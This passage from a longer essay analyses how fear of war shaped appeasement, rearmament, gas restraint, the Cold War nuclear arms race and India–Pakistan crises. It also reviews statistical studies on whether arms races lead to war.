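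Enemy attack killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the deaths the committee had expected in two months. In the worst month, bombing killed or seriously injured about 16,000 people in Britain, according to Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008). Germany had designed its air force largely to support its army, as a letter in The Spectator (1988) points out, but Britain's air force believed in bombing cities and assumed that Germany would do the same. The letter also suggests that air force enthusiasts may have encouraged the public's fears to win funding at the expense of the other services.

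### How fear gave Hitler room

This fear affected British policy in two ways. First, it encouraged appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Germany in the hope of avoiding war. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Winston Churchill later recalled that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* treats the fear of bombing as one of the main influences on appeasement. Britain also appeased Germany because many British people thought the Sudeten Germans had a fair complaint, and because it was short of allies willing to fight.

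Fear of bombing also drove rearmament. Between 1934 and 1939 the Air Ministry drew up expansion plans for the Royal Air Force, lettered A to M. At first it concentrated on bombers, hoping the threat of retaliation would deter Germany. From late 1937 ministers put more emphasis on fighters, which were cheaper and could defend British cities. The same fear therefore made Britain less willing to fight but more willing to join an arms race, as Richardson's model would suggest.

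In the bargaining model, a state known to dread war has to accept worse terms. If each side is equally likely to win, and the cost of war to Britain rises from 20 to 45 percent of what is at stake, the largest share Britain will concede to Germany to avoid fighting rises from 70 to 95 percent. Hitler did not know exactly how much Britain would concede, but he could see that its government badly wanted peace. Britain and France kept the peace during the Munich crisis by making Czechoslovakia cede territory to Germany. The territory included the Czech border fortifications, and losing them made Germany's next demand harder to resist.

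Hitler broke the agreement in March 1939 by occupying Prague, and Britain then promised to defend Poland. When Germany invaded Poland in September, Britain and France declared war. Britain's official forecasts of bombing were higher than ever by then, although its fighters and radar had also improved. The government still feared war, but it had concluded that further concessions would not satisfy Hitler and that Britain's future was at stake, so the expectation of disaster no longer kept it out.

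### Why Germany fought in 1939

In an interview with Laurence Rees, the economic historian Adam Tooze says that the German army's 1936 rearmament programme was already unsustainable, and that one German arms expert saw that the government would eventually have to slow it down, stop it or go to war. In late 1938 the regime also planned an air force of 20,000 aircraft. Tooze estimates that the air force alone would have used about a third of Germany's output in peacetime.

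A shortage of foreign currency to pay for imports forced the German government to cut arms production in early 1939, just as Britain was speeding up its own. History Notes (2008), summarising Tooze's book on the Nazi economy, reports that in the summer of 1939 Germany had Europe's largest and most combat-ready army and its best air force, but expected to lose this lead sooner than it had planned. Tooze says that Hitler thought Germany's chances of winning were poor in 1939 and correctly expected them to get worse between 1940 and 1942.

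This resembles Germany's position in 1914, except that this time Germany had largely caused the shift in power itself, because Britain and France were rearming mainly in response to German rearmament. A state that starts an arms race may gain a temporary lead and then be tempted to use it before its rivals catch up.

Spending on the arms race also made peace less attractive. In Powell's example of armed peace, raising arms spending from 5 to 20 percent of the rivals' combined income would raise the share of their resources that war could destroy and still be worthwhile from about a fifth to almost a third.

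But the model does not explain why Hitler refused to slow down. *Flucht nach vorn*, a study of the prewar Nazi economy, describes an alternative in which Germany would have cut spending and moved resources from heavy industry to consumer goods and exports. Historians also disagree about how serious the crisis was, and Richard Overy has argued it did not push Hitler into war. Tooze himself attributes much of Hitler's behavior to ideology. In his account, Hitler saw history as a racial struggle and believed a Jewish conspiracy based in the United States stood behind Britain and France. Economic pressure may explain why he fought in 1939 instead of a few years later, but he had intended to fight from the start.

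Hitler was also unusually willing to gamble. In attacking France in 1940, Germany sent most of its best forces through the Ardennes forest, and its commanders knew that failure would probably lose them the war. In the autumn of 1939, the head of the army's general staff, Franz Halder, had so little confidence in Hitler's strategy that he carried a loaded pistol to their meetings and thought about shooting him. The prospect of a ruinous war does little to deter a leader who accepts that risk, especially if he can overrule advisers who do not.

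### Why Japan attacked in 1941

Japan's leaders were not very confident, despite Hitler's later victories. Their country had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on American oil. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, from which it could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off the oil. Japanese military leaders estimated that their reserves would last two years at most.

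The American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. According to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*, a government research institute reported that Japan had no chance of winning. Japan's leaders hoped to seize South-East Asia quickly, fortify it, and make a long war so expensive that the Americans would negotiate.

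The political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the common view that Japan's decision to go to war was irrational. HistoryNet summarises Japan's options as accepting economic ruin, giving in to American demands that it leave China, or starting a war with a much stronger country. Suppose its leaders counted giving in as a loss of 100, defeat in war as a loss of 120, and victory as no loss. They would then prefer war if they saw more than about a 17 percent chance of winning. Their choice depended on how much worse defeat looked than peace, and to them the difference was small.

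Sagan calls Japan's decision to go to war rational in the sense that its leaders consciously calculated how best to serve a consistent set of values, but those values could still be disastrous. Japan could have survived without its conquests in China, and it became far richer after losing its whole empire. Its leaders also misjudged their enemy. The surprise attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans much less willing to negotiate.

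The huge expansion of the US Navy that Congress had approved in 1940 made the decision more urgent. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Japan had left the naval treaties because it resented a limit of 60 percent, but without a treaty it faced an American shipbuilding industry that it could not match. Katō had seen this danger in 1922, when he accepted limits on Japan's fleet in return for limits on the American one.

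The American oil embargo failed as a deterrent partly because it made peace unattractive to Japan. American leaders hoped to stop Japan's expansion with economic pressure and the threat of a war it would lose. But as Japan's oil ran down, waiting became more dangerous, and its leaders decided to fight while they still could.

### Poison gas, the weapon most of them held back

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured around a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its production, and many countries reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used it first. The main European powers therefore kept making it. They had large stocks in the Second World War but, apart from isolated incidents, did not use them in battle.

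Fear of retaliation was an important reason why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other. Germany had invented nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but it did not recognise its advantage. In 1943 one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. He was wrong, but German leaders could not be sure. German cities were also increasingly exposed to Allied bombers. Churchill was ready to use mustard gas against an invasion in 1940, and in 1944 he asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany might retaliate.

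Gas was also less useful than its reputation suggested. Britain had spent years preparing for it, making 19.5 million filter containers for civilian gas masks by the end of 1937 and handing out about 38 million masks during the Munich crisis. Gas could also slow the side that used it, since its own troops would have to cross contaminated ground in protective clothing. This made it a poor fit for Germany's fast campaigns of 1939 to 1941. The German army also relied on many horses, which were hard to protect. Many officers and political leaders found gas repugnant, though it is hard to say how much their distaste would have mattered if gas had seemed likely to bring an easy victory.

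States were much less restrained in using gas against people who could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937 but used almost none against American and British forces. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China. Germany did not use gas against the Allied armies, but it murdered millions of Jews and other defenceless people with gas in its camps and killing centres.

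Britain and Germany found it easier to refrain from using gas than to limit bombing. Each side could recognise a gas attack and answer it in kind, and neither expected to lose much by holding back. Bombing had no such clear limit. Attacks on factories and docks also killed people who lived nearby, and the two sides moved by stages to burning whole cities. Both countries feared gas, but they still fought each other and kept stockpiles of it until the war ended.

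## The Cold War: nuclear restraint and nuclear arms racing

Britain and Germany fought the Second World War without using poison gas on each other's armies. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided any declared or general war with each other, but they spent four decades enlarging and improving their nuclear arsenals. Scholars still disagree about how much of that peace came from fear of nuclear war, and about why both governments kept preparing for a war they feared.

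### The warheads and the bill

The United States had about 1,400 nuclear bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953 and more than 24,000 when he left in 1961, most of them for the battlefield. These figures come from *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998), which summarises *Atomic Audit*, the first full study of what the American programme cost. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Pentagon figures in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* show that it had fallen to 22,217 by 1989, the year the Berlin Wall came down.

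The Soviet build-up started later and lasted longer. The Soviet Union had perhaps 2,500 warheads in 1961 and overtook the United States in the late 1970s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world total peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986 and that the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia built 97 percent of all the warheads ever made.

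From 1940 to 1996 the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons in 1996 prices, about 29 percent of its military spending, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 86 percent of the money went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried the bombs, on defences, and on systems for targeting and control, rather than on the bombs themselves. Schwartz, whose team made the estimate, calls the total a minimum. The team had to guess how much of the spending on ordinary forces was for nuclear weapons, and chose 15 percent, or $1.2 trillion. If the true share was 20 percent, the total would be $400 billion higher.

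American officials often said the country needed far fewer nuclear weapons than it had. In 1957 the head of the navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, when the United States already had almost six times as many warheads. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the equivalent of 400 megatons would be enough, when the stockpile held almost 17,000. These comparisons somewhat overstate the excess, because a Soviet first strike would have destroyed part of the stockpile and many of the weapons were meant to defend Europe. But the gap is too large for either reason to explain all of it.

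### Korea, Berlin and Cuba

In the Korean War of 1950–53, American and Soviet airmen fought each other. Soviet pilots flew combat missions in jets with Chinese and North Korean markings. Moscow kept them away from the front line, where the Americans might have captured one. Washington knew about them but said nothing, since publicity might have brought demands for a wider war. President Truman also refused to bomb China, and in 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly pressed to expand the war.

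Fear of nuclear retaliation explains only a small part of Truman's restraint in Korea, because the Soviet Union could hardly have hit American cities yet. His advisers worried more that a big war in Asia would leave Europe exposed to the Soviet army. China, which had no nuclear weapons, was less restrained and attacked American forces in late 1950. Lieber and Press treat this as evidence that fear of nuclear attack is weaker than many people think. Craig and Amadae (2021) reply in a review of their book, *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, that the theory of the nuclear revolution is about nuclear powers attacking each other. That is fair, but it also means that the Korean War is weak evidence for the theory.

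Berlin was a harder test. The western half of the city lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, and the United States and its allies could not have defended it without nuclear weapons. In 1948, when Stalin blocked the roads and railways, Truman flew in supplies instead of sending an armed convoy, and Soviet forces let the aircraft through. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave. By then Soviet nuclear weapons could devastate Western Europe, and Britain's prime minister told Eisenhower that eight bombs would destroy Britain.

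In July 1961 Thomas Schelling wrote a paper advising President Kennedy on what to do if fighting broke out. According to the historian Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, Schelling thought any nuclear strike should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a general war, not to win the battle. The paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy, according to his national security adviser. But Soviet leaders might have mistaken a strike meant to frighten them for the start of a full attack and launched all their nuclear weapons.

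East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and the Americans did not try to knock it down. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint for about 16 hours before both sides pulled back. Gavin suggests that nuclear weapons may have caused the Berlin crisis as well as contained it, because without them the United States would have been unlikely to promise to defend such an exposed city. They may also have made the crisis harder to settle, since any concession would have made the American promise look weak.

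The following October, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike, but the air force could promise to destroy only about 90 percent of the missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying weapons and agreed to remove the missiles six days after Kennedy announced the blockade. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

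Craig and Amadae emphasise that the United States made these concessions although it had far more nuclear weapons. This fits Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction. It isn't conclusive, though, because Kennedy did get the missiles out, and the United States had much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean.

Both leaders also took serious risks before they settled. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he meant nuclear war, the simple version of Fearon's auction implies that he should have held out only if removing the missiles was worth at least half as much to him as avoiding such a war. It is hard to believe he valued it that highly, so he probably expected to be able to stop in time. But neither leader had full control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy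 decided not to retaliate. American planners didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts of what happened on board differ. According to one officer who was there, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

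Craig and Amadae say that American and Soviet leaders avoided direct showdowns for the rest of the Cold War. That is broadly right, although in October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops into the Arab-Israeli war.

### False alarms and luck

Nuclear war could also have started by mistake. On 9 November 1979, American warning centres showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines.

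On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on clouds rather than rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not be sure the alarm was false, but he reported it as false because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad.

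According to many accounts, Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise held that November, for preparations for an attack. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, thinks these accounts have probably exaggerated how far Soviet leaders believed that NATO was preparing to attack.

In most of these cases, people checked one source of warning against another, so safety did not depend on luck alone. But decades without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for 42 years before it broke up. The chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war was 66 percent if the annual risk was 1 percent, and still 43 percent if the risk was 2 percent. Someone who started out thinking annual risks of 0.1 percent and 2 percent were equally likely should, after 42 years without nuclear war, think the lower figure only about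 69 percent likely.

### Why mutual vulnerability did not end the race

Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, leading theorists of the nuclear revolution, thought that the race should have ended once both sides had a secure second-strike capability, because more warheads would then add nothing. If no state can be confident of disarming another, Waltz wrote, "force comparisons are irrelevant", a remark that the historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*. In 1989 Jervis wrote that mutual second-strike capability should also lead to peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that depended little on who had more weapons.

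The arms race continued even though the peace lasted. Timing partly explains this. Craig and Amadae report that Lieber and Press date mutual assured destruction only from 1965. The American stockpile peaked two years later and then shrank, so the largest American increase in numbers came before there was, according to the theory, any reason to stop. The theory does not explain well the competition of the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet stockpile grew several times over and the United States made its missiles much more accurate.

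In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press try to explain why the superpowers "raced so feverishly" and why rivalry continues today. According to Avey's summary in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), they argue that weapons that can survive an attack today may not survive one in ten years, so a state that wants to be sure of retaliating must keep improving its forces. They also think a small arsenal can be dangerous for its owner once a war begins, because the enemy has a strong reason to try to destroy the arsenal.

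Brendan Green goes further and argues that racing was worthwhile. He reviewed about 20,000 pages of American documents, mainly from 1969 to 1979, and found that American leaders did not regard the nuclear stalemate as permanent. In his view, a state can gain from racing by making its rival less sure of being able to retaliate, even if it never becomes able to disarm that rival. The rival may then start fewer crises or spend heavily on protecting its weapons. Allies may also trust the leading state's promise to defend them.

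In a roundtable on Green's book (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues 2021, *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*), Charles Glaser says he thinks the United States' ability to retaliate was never in real doubt. Soviet forces could not find American missile submarines, and an attack on either the bombers or the land-based missiles would have given the United States warning to launch the other. But he accepts that the Soviet Union had some reason to worry about its own future ability to retaliate, because its submarines were vulnerable. By the time its land-based missiles were becoming easier to destroy, it had improved its submarines and begun to deploy mobile missiles.

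Jervis made a similar concession in his 2020 reply to the other contributors to Gavin's roundtable. He had underestimated how much American leaders wanted to escape mutual vulnerability, and had wrongly assumed that Soviet submarines were safe. He wrote that scholars could easily say superiority was useless, but presidents felt a duty to bring their country through a nuclear war as well as possible if one came. He still believed that in crises both governments had behaved as though a nuclear war would be an unimaginable disaster.

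These findings suggest that the race continued because the United States wanted an edge and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear that the Americans might get one. That could have happened even if American leaders had all been confident in their own retaliation, but many were not. Intelligence agencies also told them that Soviet leaders might think a nuclear war survivable, partly because the Soviet Union had built deep shelters for party officials.

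Military organisations had interests of their own too. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, another collection of essays on Green's book, Scott Sagan describes a 1974 order that the war plan should allow the president to spare Soviet cities. The targeting staff defined "city" so that the plan would still have destroyed them all, and civilian officials did not find out until the 1980s. Schwartz writes that in the same year, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked for forces that could destroy 70 percent of the Soviet industry needed for recovery. Planners misread this as 70 percent of every factory, which created a requirement for perhaps several thousand extra weapons.

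Green replies that his documents repeatedly show civilian leaders choosing to compete. Both accounts can be true, since presidents may choose a race without controlling its details. Craig and Amadae also warn against assuming that a policy must make strategic sense because it lasted for decades. The United States, for example, refused to recognise communist China for about thirty years before reversing its policy. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw-man version of the theory. The criticism has some merit, because Glaser's version always allowed states to respond when a rival threatened their retaliatory forces.

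China is a difficult case for Green's argument. In 2013, almost half a century after its first test, it had only about 250 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had thousands. Fiona Cunningham argues in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues that China's behavior roughly fits the theory and that the United States may be the exception. China has since built up its arsenal quickly, and in 2022 the Pentagon expected it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. China's record shows that a nuclear power can stay out of an arms race for decades, but the recent build-up suggests that such restraint may not last.

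### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would probably have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. Most other critics of the nuclear revolution accept that the weapons made war between great powers less likely. In his view, both superpowers had gained a great deal from the Second World War and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolutions abroad over a direct attack on the West. Memories of the last war were frightening enough to discourage another, and Soviet leaders knew what American industry could produce in a long war. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to jumping from the fifth, arguing that the first is more terrifying but hardly anyone who is reasonably happy would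 do either.

Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, however. Mueller blames the war in Europe largely on Hitler, who was unusually willing to take risks, and no Soviet leader was like Hitler. But Japan's leaders also chose war in 1941, and they would probably have found it much harder to imagine a limited war against a country that could destroy Tokyo within hours.

There was only one Cold War, so nobody can say what would have happened without the bomb. Berlin is an especially hard case. If Gavin is right, there might have been no crisis there in 1958–61 without nuclear weapons, so they may get credit for preventing some wars that threatened only because of them. It still seems likely that they added to the caution Mueller describes, especially in Cuba, though how much is uncertain.

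### From the hotline to the INF treaty

The Cuban crisis frightened both governments into their first important agreements on nuclear weapons. The table lists what they agreed to over the next 25 years.

| Agreement | What it did | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | The whole arms race, since it limited no weapons |
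| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and the design of new warheads |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Restricted each side's missile defences to two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors at each | Research on missile defence and the build-up of offensive weapons |
| SALT interim agreement, May 1972 | Capped launchers for long-range land-based missiles and for submarine missiles for five years | Extra warheads on each missile, better accuracy, bombers and cruise missiles |
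| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft |

The test ban was a response to a public health problem as well as to the fear of war. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 79. Schwartz calculates that 57 percent of all the explosive power ever set off in the atmosphere came in the 16 months from September 1961 to December 1962. Radioactive fallout was appearing in milk and children's teeth. The two sides could not agree to ban underground tests, partly because the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Underground testing continued, and the United States spent more than $1.6 billion over 30 years to stay ready to resume atmospheric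 tests.

The crisis also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles. Soon afterwards the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The crisis was not the only cause of the build-up, since Soviet leaders had planned some of it beforehand. But the fear it caused led Moscow to accept a hotline and to buy more weapons, much as fear of bombing had led Britain to appease Hitler and to rearm.

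By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in missiles, and the two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, was the closest they came to accepting mutual vulnerability. If either side had built a good defence, the other would have needed more missiles to get through it, so limiting defences removed one reason to race. The defences also did not work very well, which made them easier to give up. By 1996 the United States had spent about $100 billion on missile defence, and Schwartz judged that it was not much closer to a system that worked.

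The cap on launchers did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By 1972 the United States was already fitting missiles with multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, that could each hit a different target. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, so 550 launchers carried 1,650 warheads. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs.

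Green thinks this gap suited the Americans. They feared that the Soviet Union could win a race in numbers, because its government could raise money for weapons more easily. They expected to win a race in technology, so they used arms control to limit numbers while protecting their freedom to compete in technology. Schlesinger told a British minister that he liked cruise missiles partly because they made agreements harder to verify. The SALT limits slowed the race in numbers, but they also helped the United States compete in technology.

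The INF Treaty was different because it got rid of weapons the two sides had recently deployed. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, and let inspectors into each other's bases. The treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads. Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both seem to have meant it, but Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending and wanted better relations with the West.

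Warhead numbers fell sharply only after the United States and the Soviet Union had less to fight about. By 2013 the world had about 17,000 warheads, counting retired ones that were still intact, compared with more than 70,000 in 1986. Leaders had feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War, so fear alone cannot explain why the deep cuts came at its end. Fear did help produce limits in 1963 and 1972, but these mostly left each side free to compete in other ways.

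### Small wars under the nuclear shield

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that when the nuclear balance is stable, and both sides know that neither can win an all-out nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. In a passage that Avey quotes, Snyder included conventional war and even "the limited use of nuclear weapons" among these smaller conflicts.

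The paradox depends on leaders' confidence that a small war will stay small. Suppose a government values the gains from an attack at 10 and the losses from the fighting at 5. If the worst outcome is a war with losses of 100, the attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a war is below 5 percent. If the worst outcome is a nuclear war with losses of 1,000, the chance has to be below 0.5 percent. Nuclear weapons therefore encourage small wars only if they reduce the chance of escalation by a larger factor than they increase the losses from it. Jervis relied on the opposite effect when he argued that the superpowers would avoid fighting each other in Europe because any fighting there could get out of control.

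The superpowers avoided war with each other in Europe, but they fought through others elsewhere. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, whose forces killed tens of thousands of Americans. In the 1980s the United States armed the Afghan rebels who fought the Soviet army, and about 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. These wars and others in Angola, Ethiopia and Central America killed millions of local people. The historian Jayita Sarkar, writing in Mahnken's roundtable, criticises accounts of the Cold War peace that ignore these wars.

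These wars are not clear evidence for the paradox, however. Great powers supported each other's enemies long before 1945, and many of the wars grew out of local quarrels or the end of European empires. Nuclear weapons probably encouraged the superpowers to compete where neither had vital interests, but the wars might well have happened anyway.

India and Pakistan offer a closer test because their own armies have fought each other. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In the spring of 1999, Pakistan sent soldiers disguised as militants across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, to seize mountain positions near Kargil. Its commanders apparently expected fear of nuclear war to limit India's response. India fought for two months to retake the positions but ordered its air force not to cross the line, although this made the fighting harder. By most estimates, more than 1,000 soldiers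 died. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure.

The possibility of nuclear war may therefore have both encouraged Pakistan's attack and limited India's reply. Nuclear weapons did not help Pakistan gain territory, at Kargil or later. The Kargil war was small compared with the war of 1971, fought before either country had a nuclear arsenal, in which India captured about 90,000 prisoners and helped split Pakistan in two.

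Since then India has gradually grown bolder. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan itself. In Gavin's roundtable, Nina Tannenwald sees that crisis as a sign that both countries were adopting a strategy of deliberate escalation, which nuclear powers are not supposed to do.

The fighting in May 2025 escalated much further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two sides dispute how many. Over the next three days they attacked each other with drones and missiles. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages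 Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

The four days of fighting killed fewer than 100 people, by each government's count of its own losses, far fewer than died at Kargil. But India had struck deep inside Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country, and attacks near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters could have looked like the start of an attempt to disarm it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would respond to future terrorist attacks on its own terms. If both governments conclude from the 2025 fighting that they can bomb each other's air bases without serious nuclear risk, they may start the next crisis with larger attacks.

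## What the statistics say about arms races, trade and war

The arms race before 1914 ended in a general war and the Cold War arms race did not, so there are precedents for both outcomes. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to work out which is more common by comparing large numbers of disputes, wars and military budgets.

### How often arms races end in war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. To decide whether a dispute had followed an arms race, he estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing and multiplied the two rates. Of the 28 disputes with a high product, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

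Critics soon found problems with this result. Multiplying the rates can make one country's build-up look like a race. Growth of 30 percent on one side and 3 percent on the other gives 90, about the same as 9.5 percent on both. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies in a world war separately, so a war of four countries against three would count as twelve wars. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index, and in 1983 he recoded the disputes with a simpler rule, which counted an arms race only if both sides had raised spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years before the dispute. In one of his tests, 3 of 13 disputes after an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the other 73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

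Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing different definitions of an arms race on different lists of disputes. One definition was Diehl's. Another, from Michael Horn, required a country's military spending to be growing unusually fast for that country and accelerating. In every combination, disputes after an arms race were more likely to become wars, even when she left out the most doubtful pairs from the world wars.

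These studies all started from disputes that had already begun, so they left out any arms race that frightened two rivals into avoiding disputes. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, and the races showed no deterrent effect.

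*Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, a newer dataset for teaching, largely follows Gibler and colleagues' definition of an arms race. Both rivals must increase their spending or troops by at least 8 percent a year for at least three years, and historical evidence must suggest that they were arming against each other. The dataset drops some of the original cases, such as a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, when the two countries were already at war.

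| Source | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's definition | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the last two rows, the risk of war is about three times as high after an arms race. But more than half of the wars in Sample's test had no arms race before them, and roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars. The latter figure may overstate how often countries avoided war, because Sample found that many of them were at war with each other within five years.

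A later study may be the most relevant to the United States and China. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to smaller states and found that arms races raised the risk of war between two great powers and between two minor powers, but not between a great power and a minor one. Among great powers, however, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons could have broken the link between arms races and war, but the pattern would also have disappeared if great powers had stopped fighting each other for any other reason, because there would have been no wars for a study to link to arms races.

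### Rivals who expect war also arm

The correlation could exist even if arms races had no effect on war. Suppose that 100 pairs of bitter rivals each have a 30 percent chance of war and 100 milder pairs each have a 4 percent chance, whether or not they race. If 80 of the bitter pairs race but only 10 of the milder ones do, then 27 percent of the racing pairs will fight, compared with 9 percent of the rest, which is almost exactly the gap Sample found.

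Gibler and colleagues tried to account for this with a model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of war. Arms races were still associated with both, but no model can fully adjust for hostility that researchers can't measure. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, and scholars still disagree. Ioannis Nioutsikos, who thinks the debate has reached something of a stalemate, suggests using statistics to find the build-ups and then studying each one for evidence of what the leaders behind it wanted.

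Even if arms races cause some wars, a government may still be right to join one. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming may be the best policy for a state in a threatening enough situation, despite the risk of provoking a war. It would be wrong to conclude from the table that such a state could have made itself safer by holding back.

The spending figures are also uncertain. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that missing values and measurement errors threaten existing findings, and they combine many sources to produce better estimates. Budgets are a particularly poor guide to a race in technology. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a dataset that records when each state adopted 31 kinds of weapon, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers could use it to study races to get new weapons first, which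 resemble the competition over military AI more closely than the spending races Wallace studied.

### Whether costlier wars are rarer

The arms race studies test the cost of war only indirectly. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) test it more directly in *Military Spending and War*, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. They found that higher military spending makes wars deadlier. A 12 percent increase, about the average change from one year to the next, went with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year. The same increase had no clear effect on the risk of conflict in the next few years, but ten years later the risk was 2 percent lower than average. Countries in the data were in some kind of armed conflict 26 percent of the time, so this is a fall to about 25.5 percent.

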